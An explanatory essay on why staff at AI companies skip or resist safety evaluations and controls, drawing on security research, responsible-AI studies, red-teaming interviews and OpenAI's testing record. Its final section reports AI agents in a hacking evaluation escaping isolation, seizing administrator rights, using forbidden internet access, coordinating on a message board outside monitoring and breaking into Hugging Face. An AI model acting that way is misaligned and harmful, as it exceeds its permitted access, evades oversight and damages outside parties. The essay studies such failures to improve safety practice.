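# Getting staff at AI companies to adopt evidence-based safety practices

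## What safety practices ask of staff, and why staff refuse

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies ask their staff to test models before release, work within security limits, and stop at set points to get approval. The only purpose of these tasks is to prevent harm. An evidence-based safety practice is an evaluation, security control or procedure recommended because data, tests or past incidents suggest that it reduces harm. Even a well-designed practice can fail when several hundred busy people have to carry it out. Researchers have studied this failure for longer in corporate information security than in AI companies, and the main explanations come from that field.

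Safety and security specialists recommend a safety practice and usually write the rule requiring it. Managers set the deadlines and decide what counts as good work. Researchers, engineers and product staff must follow the rule on top of their regular work, and they seldom have a say in its wording. *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), a study of security rules in large companies, reports that employees have no insight into how policies are made. Policymakers write down how they believe employees should behave, and add whatever regulators and auditors require.

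A safety evaluation tests what harmful things an AI model can do or tends to do. One example comes from *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. Testers see how a model responds to a written scene in which its human captor is looking away, car keys and a gun are in view, and other AI systems have signalled an uprising. The post also describes a procedure in which the people in charge ask, before each step up in capability, whether the next system is safe to run, and pause the project indefinitely if they cannot answer. An everyday security control is to issue staff encrypted USB drives, so that whoever finds a lost drive cannot read its files.

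Different kinds of evidence support these practices. Past incidents support using the encrypted drive, since people do lose drives and laptops. An evaluation result is good evidence of how the model performs on that test, but much weaker evidence that testing prevents later harm. The pause procedure rests on expert judgement, because nobody can point to a catastrophe that such a pause averted. A trial comparing harm in teams that follow a practice with harm in similar teams that don't would provide stronger evidence than any of these. For rare harms, such a trial would need a very large number of teams or a very long time.

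### Adoption and paper compliance

Adoption means doing a practice as intended and continuing to do it, while paper compliance requires only a record of it. For example, a team that runs its safety evaluation on last month's version of a model can still mark the evaluation complete for this month's release.

Companies often measure what is on record because it is easier to reach. In access control, Kirlappos and colleagues observed, firms tend to check whether each employee's access rights are still appropriate, but not whether an employee has a document they should not have. A lack of complaints is just as poor a measure. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of one multinational company, where the lack of complaints had looked like success, and found many workarounds that neither the security department nor senior management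 could see.

The LessWrong post raises the same worry about AI companies, that employees may give safety processes "token lip service" and then get round them instead of following them. It gives no figures for how often this happens. Its evidence is the writer's conversations with people at AI companies and experience of trying to change organisations' culture.

### Four reasons why a practice goes undone

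A manager who sees that staff are not following a rule usually sees only that. The cause may be any of the following:

- they disagree with the evidence, and think the practice does little or no good
- they accept the evidence, but the practice costs too much of their own work
- they cannot do it, for lack of time, skill or a working tool
- they do not know that the rule exists or that it applies to them.

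Strictly speaking, staff resist a practice only when they could follow it but choose not to, because they disagree with it or find it too burdensome. A lecture on risk won't help an engineer who has no access to the testing tool, and improving the tool will do little to persuade someone who thinks the test is worthless.

The interviews in the 2014 paper show that much non-compliance involves no hostility to security. All 118 employees knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 62 said the company communicated poorly about security, and the three managers in the sample, who were responsible for their teams' conduct, had received no security training. Fifteen employees were trying to behave securely without knowing of any relevant policy. One of them cleared confidential papers off the desk at night, as the company's clear-desk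 policy required, but had never heard of the policy.

Employees were also often unable to comply. Kirlappos and colleagues heard from 38 employees who had made their own arrangements because IT support was slow. One new team member waited about four months for access to the systems he needed and used other people's logins in the meantime. The 2013 paper also describes encrypted drives too small for the files, full network storage, and more passwords than anyone could remember. In such cases employees had to either break the rule or stop working, and most assumed the company would rather they broke the rule.

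In the 2014 paper, "shadow security" means the precautions staff devise for themselves when they think they cannot follow the official ones. For example, someone copies a file to an unencrypted drive and then deletes it, wrongly believing that deletion makes the data unrecoverable. These staff care about security but have not adopted the official practice. One person can also have several reasons for not following a policy. An employee who used an unencrypted drive explained that he did not have an encrypted one, and also that his way was "quicker, easier than having to follow the policy".

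These figures may over-represent people with an interest in security, or a grievance about it, because the employees volunteered through a company newsletter. They described their own conduct, and nobody checked their accounts. The 2014 paper builds on categories from an earlier analysis of the same interviews, apparently the one in the 2013 paper, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

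### The compliance budget

The best-developed theory of why staff refuse concerns the burden of complying. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. It concludes that the burdens and benefits to the individual employee, both actual and expected, mattered most. The paper uses "compliance budget" to mean the limited effort that employees will put into rules that do not help them with their own work.

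Roughly, each rule uses up some of a person's budget for effort, and the effort adds up over the day as they enter passwords, request approvals and wait on slow encrypted connections. While the total stays below their threshold, they comply without much thought. Above it, they comply less, and may skip whichever rule comes next, however important it is. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the theory, puts perceived effort ahead of measurable effort, so a control that takes 20 seconds but interrupts difficult work may use up more of the budget than a two-minute form at the end of the day.

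A new rule can therefore make a company less safe even if the rule is useful, because it may displace a better one. Beautement and colleagues recommend that companies manage the compliance budget as they would a financial one, and use it where compliance matters most. The theory explains a pattern well, but it rests on a small number of interviews. The researchers did not measure the threshold, so a security department cannot use the theory to work out how many rules are too many.

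The 2013 study tested one such choice on a larger group. In a survey with 1,256 responses, employees read about a team that had to share a large set of restricted files before a deadline, but some members lacked access and new permissions took about a week. The most common choice, at 32.6%, was to email the whole archive to the team's mailing list. The same respondents rated this the second riskiest of the four options. In their comments, they explained that missing the deadline would definitely have severe consequences, while breaking policy only might have consequences.

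Managers had much the same priorities. Kirlappos and colleagues point out that companies reward employees for productivity, not security, and seldom carry out the sanctions they threaten. One of the three researchers had studied, in then-unpublished work, a firm that declared any breach of its main security rules grounds for instant dismissal. To enforce this, the firm would have had to dismiss half its workforce every month.

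### Herley's argument that refusal can be rational

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, took the point about cost further. Security specialists, he wrote, tend to regard users who ignore advice as lazy or ignorant. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that these users are making a sound economic decision. His test for a piece of advice is that its cost must be smaller than the harm it prevents:

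cost of following the advice < Δp × H

Here Δp is the reduction in the yearly probability of becoming a victim, and H is the harm to a victim. Specialists commonly apply a weaker test, which counts any advice that lowers the probability at all as good and ignores the value of the user's time.

Herley's main example is phishing, in which criminals lure people to a fake website to steal their passwords. He took an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim in a year and assumed that each victim spent 10 hours clearing up. The average loss is then 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or about 2.2 minutes per user per year. Users who spent one minute a day inspecting web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year. Even if the advice worked perfectly, following it would take about 164 times as much time as it saved.

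Herley thinks specialists miss this because they describe the worst case, while users experience the average one. When one user in 270 suffers the harm, the worst case is 270 times as bad as the average. Often the probability of harm isn't well known either. Dark Reading's *End Users Buck Security Advice For Economic Reasons* quotes Herley contrasting password advice with the advice not to drive after six beers, for which, he says, "we have data". Herley's own numbers are for consumers in about 2009, and he added a note that nobody should read the paper as encouragement to ignore security policies. He also granted that most of the advice does some good, but he objected to the effort it demands of users.

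The argument is weakest where the loss falls on someone other than the person taking the precaution. Herley's consumers risked mainly their own time, since US banks generally refunded stolen money. An employee whose account lets an intruder into a company may lose an afternoon, while the company loses its secrets and its customers lose their privacy. The employee can do the calculation correctly and still leave other people with most of the damage. If anything, this strengthens Herley's account of behaviour, since a person who bears less of the loss has even less reason to comply. But users' rejection of the advice doesn't show that it is not worth following, because H has to include everyone's losses to decide that. Herley lists support calls and damage to reputation among the banks' costs, but leaves both out of the losses he weighs against the users' effort.

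### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose an AI company introduces a security control that takes each of 500 researchers 10 minutes a day. These figures are hypothetical.

The control takes 5,000 minutes of staff time a day, or about 83 hours. At $200 an hour, this costs about $16,700 a day, or about $3.8 million over a year of 230 working days. Suppose also that the control lowers the yearly chance of a serious breach by one percentage point, from 3% to 2%. By Herley's test, it is worth the cost only if a breach costs more than about $383 million.

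Now suppose that a breach would cost $1 billion in all, of which $200 million falls on the company and $800 million on customers and other outsiders. The control is then clearly worth having for everyone taken together, at $10 million of expected benefit for $3.8 million of cost. The parties see it differently:

| Party | Cost per year | Expected gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | About 38 hours of working time | Very little |
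| The company | $3.8 million in paid time | $2 million |
| Customers and other outsiders | Nothing | $8 million |

The researcher's 38 hours are included in the company's $3.8 million, unless the researcher makes them up in the evening. Either way, they add up to nearly a full working week, and if the deadlines do not move, the researcher feels the loss first. The company loses $1.8 million a year on the control. If it considered only its own accounts, it would drop the control, and the finance department would agree with the staff who complained about it.

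One commenter in the LessWrong discussion concluded that outside force, and probably only outside force, makes companies build a culture of responsibility, because laws and fines turn other people's losses into the company's own. The commenter said this had happened in banking and biomedical research, but gave no data. The example supports the weaker claim that a company can have a financial reason to under-protect outsiders even when all its managers reason correctly.

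People are least likely to agree on the example's estimate that the control reduces the annual chance of a breach by one percentage point. If the true reduction is a tenth of a point, a breach has to cost more than $3.8 billion before the control pays for itself. If it is two points, about $192 million is enough. Suppose a security specialist and an engineer agree that a breach would cost $600 million in total. The specialist expects a reduction of one point, which makes the control worth $6 million a year, while the engineer expects 0.3 points, which makes it worth $1.8 million. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but because the control costs about $3.8 million a year, the specialist concludes that it is worth the money and the engineer concludes that it isn't.

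Specialists and engineers will not soon settle this disagreement through experience. A company with a 3% yearly chance of a breach has about a 74% chance of going ten years without one, and at 2% the chance is about 82%. After a decade without a breach, the specialist can think the control worked while the engineer thinks it was never necessary.

### Rules that staff read as protection from blame

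When staff cannot see that a rule prevents harm, they often suspect that it was written to protect the organisation from blame.

A commenter on the LessWrong post who had talked to people in biology laboratories reported a version of this complaint. They found some rules far too strict, such as one that required 15 minutes of hand-washing after a spill on the skin. Laboratory workers have a fair idea of what they are handling and its dangers, so they thought the rules served to protect the institution and slowed their work for no good reason. The commenter suggested a correct protocol, perhaps with the rules that matter kept separate from those that exist to protect the institution, so that people do not learn to ignore all of them. According to the post, some engineers similarly came to regard many security procedures as theatre after bad experiences with overzealous testing.

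This is second-hand talk on a forum, mostly about biology, but it describes an effect that the compliance budget leaves out. A rule that staff believe is for show takes effort to follow and also lowers their trust in the next rule from the same department. Kirlappos and colleagues describe the same effect in corporate security, where frustration with burdensome rules led employees to discount anything further the security staff told them.

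Staff can also be wrong about which rules are for show. Another commenter described his wife's former workplace, a high-containment laboratory that worked with the virus that causes COVID-19. Entry required about a month of safety training and an exam, and the staff held advanced degrees. They still put off replacing filters and batteries when their protective suits indicated they should, and worked through the night without proper sleep to finish experiments. He thought they had grown overconfident because nothing bad had happened before. Employees in the 2013 study justified unencrypted drives and shared passwords in much the same way. If a harm has a 2% or 3% chance of happening each year, a few years without it are very weak evidence that the rule was unnecessary.

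## Safety testing in product teams: the objections and what overcomes them

Product teams work to release dates, and safety evaluations often come just before them. When testers need more time, the company either cuts the testing short or delays the release. Several such decisions at OpenAI have become public since 2024.

### OpenAI's tests and release dates

In spring 2024, OpenAI was about to release GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, and had a new protocol for testing whether its models could help cause catastrophic harm. According to the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, said some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the protocol because the company's leaders had set a launch date in May. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. The tests took one week, according to The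 Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarises the Washington Post's reporting, and one source said, "We basically failed at the process." A spokesperson for OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but, as Windows Central reported, said the company had not cut corners.

In April 2025 the Financial Times published a similar story about newer models, including o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on the news site Investing.com. The newspaper reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate models. Testing of GPT-4, an earlier model, had lasted six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure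 as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

The Financial Times' sources also objected to what the tests left out. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse by training a copy of the model further, for example on biology, to find out how much it could help someone build a weapon. It had reportedly done this only with older and less capable models. Some tests also ran on "checkpoints", intermediate versions that the company went on developing, so the released model was not exactly the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

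Shorter testing need not be worse if software now does in an afternoon what used to take people a month. METR's account is better evidence on this point than the anonymous ones, because METR is a named organisation describing its own work. METR, which evaluates models in collaboration with OpenAI, said it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting that more effort would have produced higher scores. A hurried test like this tends to make a model look less capable than it is, which is the worse error when the capability is dangerous.

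In 2026 OpenAI held back two releases instead. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the release of its Astra model and working to strengthen its security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

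The public record doesn't show that the safety staff had won the argument by 2026, partly because the earlier tests gave OpenAI no published reason to wait. OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results, found o3 below the company's "High" risk threshold in all three categories it tracks. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have kept to its release date if the group had found otherwise. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly showed a specific fault, so the same decision rule could have led to a release in 2025 and a delay in 2026.

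Outside pressure had also changed by the time of the August delay. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, 15 Republican state attorneys general had by then warned OpenAI that its systems' attacks on other firms might have been illegal, and one member of Congress wanted its chief executive to testify. A press report would look the same whether the delay came from worse test results, fear of prosecution or a real change of mind among the leaders. Telling these causes apart would require internal records of who asked for a delay, on what evidence, and who refused.

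### What 161 studies of practitioners found

Researchers have studied ordinary product teams more systematically, mostly outside the companies that build the largest models. They usually study responsible AI, the industry's name for work on the fairness, safety, privacy and transparency of AI products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who do this work or work alongside it.

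Because of their methods, those studies are poor evidence of which remedy would help, though they are good evidence of what practitioners think stands in their way. Most used interviews (106 studies, with 27 participants on average), while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people while they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that met the criteria for the review, so they were partly summarising their own work.

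Awareness of responsible AI has clearly improved. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not consider fairness or explainability relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, even people without a formal role in responsible AI could explain why it mattered. Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

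Awareness has not brought staff or time. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe understaffed teams and say that managers assign engineers to build the model before anyone can assign them to test it. Product and model teams also set the schedule and budget, and testers fit their evaluation into whatever time and money remain. In two of the studies, from 2024 and 2025, practitioners said this left them doing superficial checks for bias even though they knew how to do deeper ones.

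Training is the other large gap, again in more than 120 studies. People who want to use a testing tool may not understand what it measures. One study found many practitioners running every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what the metrics meant, then picking among the results to argue that the model was fair. In another, participants who worried about sex discrimination deleted the sex column from the data, but a model can often infer sex from other columns. Such a team has a record of testing and may become more confident with little reason to be.

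Many practitioners fear that shortages turn the work into box-ticking, with documentation and evaluations completed only so they can be marked as done. Deng and colleagues also found this complaint in studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare, where laws on privacy and discrimination already apply. Companies in these fields had often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it.

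According to the review, staff skip a practice mainly because of its cost or because they are unable to do it, and much less because they don't believe in it. This may understate disbelief, since researchers recruit volunteers, and people who think responsible AI is a waste of time are unlikely to give up an hour to discuss it. People who do the work are also likely to say that it deserves more support, so 120 studies with that finding are weaker evidence than they appear.

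It is also unclear how far the findings apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the studies concern predictive systems, such as software that scores loan applications, rather than models that generate text and images. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study the leading AI developers, because the speed and stakes of the work there may create different problems.

### Resistance and inertia in red teaming

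Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that the weakness can be fixed. It puts testers in direct conflict with the people who built the product. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did this work on generative AI or worked closely with it. They included employees of technology companies, contractors hired to attack other firms' systems, and five university researchers.

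Ren and colleagues use "organisational resistance" to mean a company's refusal or delay in making the changes that a red team's findings call for. They trace it largely to timing. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after the software existed, and four described it just before public release. By then, the company welcomes a finding about a typing error in a filter, but fixing a problem in the basic design means rebuilding something it has already paid for.

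A contractor who tested weather-prediction software gave the clearest example. His team first got the system to produce entertaining fake reports of weather disasters. The leaders liked these and considered using them to promote the product on social media. Then the team got into the system through a back door and paused the sensors that fed it data. The defenders, known as the blue team, could not fix the flaw because it was in the architecture. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Another contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

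The researchers use "organisational inertia" to mean red teaming that finds little because the way the company works discourages a thorough search, even if nobody is hostile to it. One participant explained that red teamers who work closely with the developers learn how they trained the model, then look for the same kinds of faults the developers have already defended against. A risk expert testing a government chatbot described a different cause. His manager told the team to use their imagination and not to repeat attacks that people had already described online, because the engineers would have fixed those. By his account, nobody had checked that they had, although a red team ought to find known attacks that still work.

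The red team's size and seniority matter as well. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and in another case the red team consisted of four part-time interns. A company with a team like either of these could still truthfully report that it had red teamed its product.

Each of these stories comes from one person, and the researchers did not hear the managers' side. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience of red teaming. China's rules also shape the work, since some participants spent their time checking whether a chatbot would repeat terms from official lists of sensitive words. The study shows how resistance can happen, but not how common it is. Its main recommendation, to bring red teams in while the design can still change, is a sensible conclusion from the interviews, but Ren and colleagues did not compare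 early with late red teaming.

### Why product managers choose the cheaper practices

In most software companies, the product manager decides what a team works on next, so engineers and ethics specialists tend to see product managers as gatekeepers who could hold back an unsafe product if they wanted to. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Google, gathered product managers' own views through 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people.

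All the interviewees had product management titles and worked in the United States, 80% in the technology industry. The survey respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Only about half described themselves as product managers, the next largest group was product marketing staff, and only a fifth worked in information technology. Using a chatbot or similar tool at work was enough to qualify, so the survey mainly covers companies that use generative AI rather than develop it.

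About 80% of the respondents said they had adopted at least one responsible AI practice. The researchers divided the practices into those that one person can carry out and those that need training, tools or a team from the organisation.

| Practice | Share of respondents | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% | One person |
| Taking responsible AI training | 42.6% | The organisation |
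| Asking about the data or model to learn its limits | 38.3% | One person |
| Documenting data or models, and similar steps towards transparency | 30.7% | One person |
| Using methods that help explain a model's outputs | 30.4% | The organisation |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% | The organisation |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% | The organisation |
| Red teaming or other adversarial testing | 14.2% | The organisation |

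The 80% could include someone who once read a chatbot's terms of service before pasting in customer data, and nobody checked the answers.

The interviews suggest why some practices topped the list. Product managers favoured small steps, such as quickly checking that a model's output made sense or keeping private data out of an outside company's model. These steps did not slow development or need a senior manager's approval, whereas an audit or a red team exercise needed both time and permission. The compliance budget predicts the same choice, since people first do what takes the least effort. The survey only partly fits this explanation. Training came second although the organisation has to provide it, and bias testing was about as common as documentation. Perhaps people take training because their employer requires it.

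The interviewees' incentives favoured release. One, whom the paper calls Jae, said that promotions depend on shipping products, so a manager who holds a product back without being told how to proceed is mainly harming their own career. Another assumed that, with so many teams involved before a launch, colleagues must already have approved the tool as responsible, a common belief in larger companies. Engineers think the product manager decides, and the product manager thinks senior managers or a compliance team decide, so a product can go out without anyone having decided. Smith and colleagues conclude that product managers see themselves as guardrails, keeping to standards that others set.

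They also compared respondents' practices with conditions at their workplaces. Where leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that a respondent had adopted any given practice were between 1.94 and 4.42 times as high. Where there was a formal policy on generative AI, the odds of red teaming were 14.44 times as high. The paper's abstract describes this as "up to fourteen times more likely", which confuses odds with likelihood. If 10% of people without a policy did red teaming, an odds ratio of 14.44 would imply that about 62% of people with one did, or roughly six times as many. The estimate is also shaky because only about 43 respondents had done any red teaming. And companies that already have a red team tend to write policies, so the policy may not have caused the red teaming.

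### How specialists persuade their colleagues

Safety and ethics specialists can rarely order a product team to run a test, so they spend much of their time persuading. Studies describe several ways they do this. The evidence for nearly all of them is practitioners' own reports that they use the method and that it helps.

One of the easiest ways to introduce safety testing is to add safety questions to a review that the team already has to pass. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research by Deng and others in which practitioners added fairness checks to existing requirements such as privacy assessments. Privacy reviews are a good place to start because teams already take privacy seriously. In the literature review by Deng and colleagues, privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, which they attribute to privacy law. The literature review also describes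 data scientists and product managers who rewrote fairness checklists to fit their own workflows, whereas earlier studies had rarely found such checklists in daily use. This is some evidence of adoption, but it comes from practitioners' descriptions and has no comparison group. It is not known whether combined reviews catch more problems. Privacy reviews mainly cover what data a product collects, and a product can pass one while giving dangerous advice, so someone with the right expertise has to judge the answers to the added questions.

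Specialists can also show a team its own product failing. This may be more convincing than a general warning, but the evidence is weak and mixed. Deng and colleagues do not include it among the four main motivators they found. They describe teams that keep databases of failures and user complaints, which help staff understand how the product behaves, and they note that early fairness testing often followed a public incident. But when the red team for the Chinese weather software demonstrated a serious failure, the leadership stopped the red team. On a virtual try-on app for make-up and clothing, by contrast, test results at first fell short of what Apple's App Store required for release, which put the team under heavy pressure. A demonstration probably works best when the team has the means to fix the problem or when someone outside the team can block the release, though this is a guess from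 a few cases.

A third approach is to translate the finding into terms that product teams already use. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, is a study of people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. As Smith and colleagues summarise it, these specialists spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources, presenting their proposals as improvements in product quality, and asking to join projects early. For example, a specialist might say that a chatbot loses customers when it invents refund rules, without mentioning ethics. In two studies in the Deng review, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once colleagues saw that customers wanted it.

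Red teamers may find this translation hard. Ren and colleagues point out that it depends on knowing the users, and many of their participants had no contact with any. One participant was responsible for a quarter of a list of banned keywords and discussed nothing else with his team. Practitioners in many studies also objected that if a team accepts a test because it is good for business, it has a reason to drop the test when it isn't. In Deng and colleagues' study, practitioners who had argued from profit said that it tended to produce surface-level compliance. The evidence for this warning is no stronger than the evidence for using such arguments.

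Coming regulation gives specialists an argument that senior managers and lawyers already understand. Practitioners told researchers that they often present safety work as a condition of selling in a regulated market, and that the prospect of a law can bring money and staff before anyone enforces it. Deng and colleagues think this argument works best in companies with an established legal department. They also found higher awareness among European practitioners, who often mentioned the European Union's data protection law. This is slightly stronger evidence than personal reports of success, but other differences between Europe and the United States could explain it, and greater awareness doesn't necessarily lead to good testing.

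Regulation seems to produce formal requirements most reliably. The finance and healthcare companies that required fairness testing without providing experts had responded to the law, but only partly. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that her firm would aim to be the second least compliant in AI safety, because regulators would be unlikely to single it out. The researchers call this organisational "mediocracy", meaning that a company deals only with the worst cases. A specialist who wins support by citing the law may therefore get only the work that the law checks.

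The remaining approach is to put safety work into people's performance goals, as Microsoft did for security by tying it to pay and reviews. Deng and colleagues found studies in which companies judged some practitioners partly on how well they documented model evaluations, which kept them doing this laborious task. In the survey of product staff, respondents who reported clear incentives were more likely to have done six of the eight practices, including audits, bias testing and red teaming. The association was not statistically significant for the other two, privacy protection and documentation. The studies offer a statistical comparison between people only for this approach, and the result agrees with the interviews, in which product managers said they would follow whatever their leaders measured.

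This is still only an association in self-reported data. A company that takes safety seriously may both reward audits and hire auditors, and the hiring could explain the result. Performance goals also bring back the problem of paper compliance, because a team with a target of ten completed evaluations has a reason to choose easy ones. An experiment could settle some of this, for example by giving some teams the goal six months before others and having outsiders grade the quality of the tests.

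### The personal risk of raising concerns

Individual employees have to do this persuading, and some of them suffer for it. According to Ren and colleagues' summary of a study by Ali, Christin and colleagues, the specialists faced three obstacles: launches took priority over ethics, ethics was hard to capture in the metrics the companies used, and reorganisations broke up the teams and relationships the specialists relied on. Because there was no settled process for raising concerns, doing so became a personal risk, especially for workers from marginalised backgrounds. Someone who asks for a delay may damage their standing with a product manager whose help they need next month, and if the harm never happens, they cannot show that the delay achieved anything.

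The Chinese interviews show the same thing in more detail. Red teamers were often students, recent graduates or women, with little authority over the engineers whose work they criticised. At one company, managers gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women, partly because men had complained of its effects or resigned, and partly because the managers thought women were less likely to leave. Most employers offered no formal psychological support. A participant at another firm said staff had to look after their own mental health.

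This risk also limits the evidence. OpenAI's staff would talk about the GPT-4o tests only anonymously, and people who fear for their jobs may not speak to researchers at all. Inside a company, when a product team reports nothing, the tests may have found nothing, or nobody may have wanted to report what they found.

One product manager told Smith and colleagues that when leaders make it clear that they expect care, everyone else is free to say what worries them. This would be an easy way to reduce the risk of speaking up if staff believe their leaders, and they will judge by what happens to the first person who delays a launch. Some researchers in the Deng review want staff to have ways to take concerns outside the company when internal routes fail. It is still unclear who would run these external routes and how they would protect the people who use them.

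## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, but each time they let the work continue or soon restarted it. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident gives the dates of these decisions but few of the reasons for them, and it is the company's account of its own mistakes.

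### What staff saw and what they decided

Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent taking part in an improvised message board, and agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. Both behaviours later contributed to the breach. OpenAI does not name the team or say whether it told anyone or had the authority to halt the work. A halt would presumably have meant losing computing time and delaying a research model.

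On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted security responders to suspicious activity in the research network. They traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also found that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. They seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before, since OpenAI first mentions responders finding this on 5 July.

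The responders' reasoning is not public, so this is inference. An evaluation that asks agents to hack will set off security alarms. Once the responders had traced the alarm to the evaluation, they may have considered it explained and treated it much like a false alarm. Stopping the run would have interrupted a test whose results other people presumably wanted, while letting it continue seemed to endanger only OpenAI's own network. The word "advised" suggests that the on-call staff did not make the final decision. Someone else may have made it, or no decision may have been needed, because the run would continue unless someone stopped it.

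Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it stopped working. The next day, responders found that agents had taken control of it as administrators. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began to rebuild it. The security team evidently had the authority to do this, and it probably caused little further disruption, since the service had already failed.

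According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. But one team had seen messages on the board in May, and the on-call responders had identified it eight days before that response.

Evaluations resumed on 7 July, after the security team had closed the weaknesses it knew about. OpenAI does not name who approved the restart. Nobody appears to have asked whether agents that had found one way out would look for another. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

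Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI had connected it with the evaluations. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer checking whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July another alert led responders back to ExploitGym, and they began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they recognised that OpenAI's agents had probably carried out the attack, told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation entirely. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. Someone at the company could therefore stop an evaluation quickly once the evidence was alarming enough, but it is much less clear who would have stopped one in June, when the evidence was ambiguous.

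In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), posted the same day, says "should have" instead and admits that weaknesses in the company's response and escalation contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

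To judge the on-call staff fairly, we would also need to know how many similar alerts had been false alarms, and OpenAI's account doesn't include that number. Their advice on 27 June was an understandable mistake if they had investigated 200 alerts from hacking evaluations that year and found them all harmless, but it is harder to excuse if this was the only alert of its kind.

### Employees' accounts of pressure to release

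Some employees trace the problem to decisions executives made well before June, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report from late September 2026. Months before the breach, two of them warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. Workers had also asked about weaknesses in the software the company used for day-to-day safety, and said their questions were dismissed or acted on too slowly.

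OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also acknowledged that the company needed to move faster on security.

The Times' reporters saw the messages, which makes this account stronger than one based on memory alone. OpenAI's post supports part of it. The company already used software to monitor its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The monitoring covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI says it did not cover the evaluations in which the breach occurred. The employees had therefore warned about a kind of gap that existed, although their emails may not have concerned these particular tests.

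Pressure to release explains the June decision less fully. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so it had no launch to delay. But OpenAI was testing several models, and it uses such evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The company may also have a habit of keeping tests running, which could affect even runs with no launch date, but this is a guess about its culture that the timeline can't confirm.

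Outside researchers told the Times of a similar reception. In July, the security company Hacktron showed OpenAI that it could break into OpenAI's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" Hacktron had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. According to its analyst Patrick Wardle, the report made no progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. Wardle's reliance on personal contacts suggests that the official route was not working well, though two cases cannot establish how often outside warnings met such problems.

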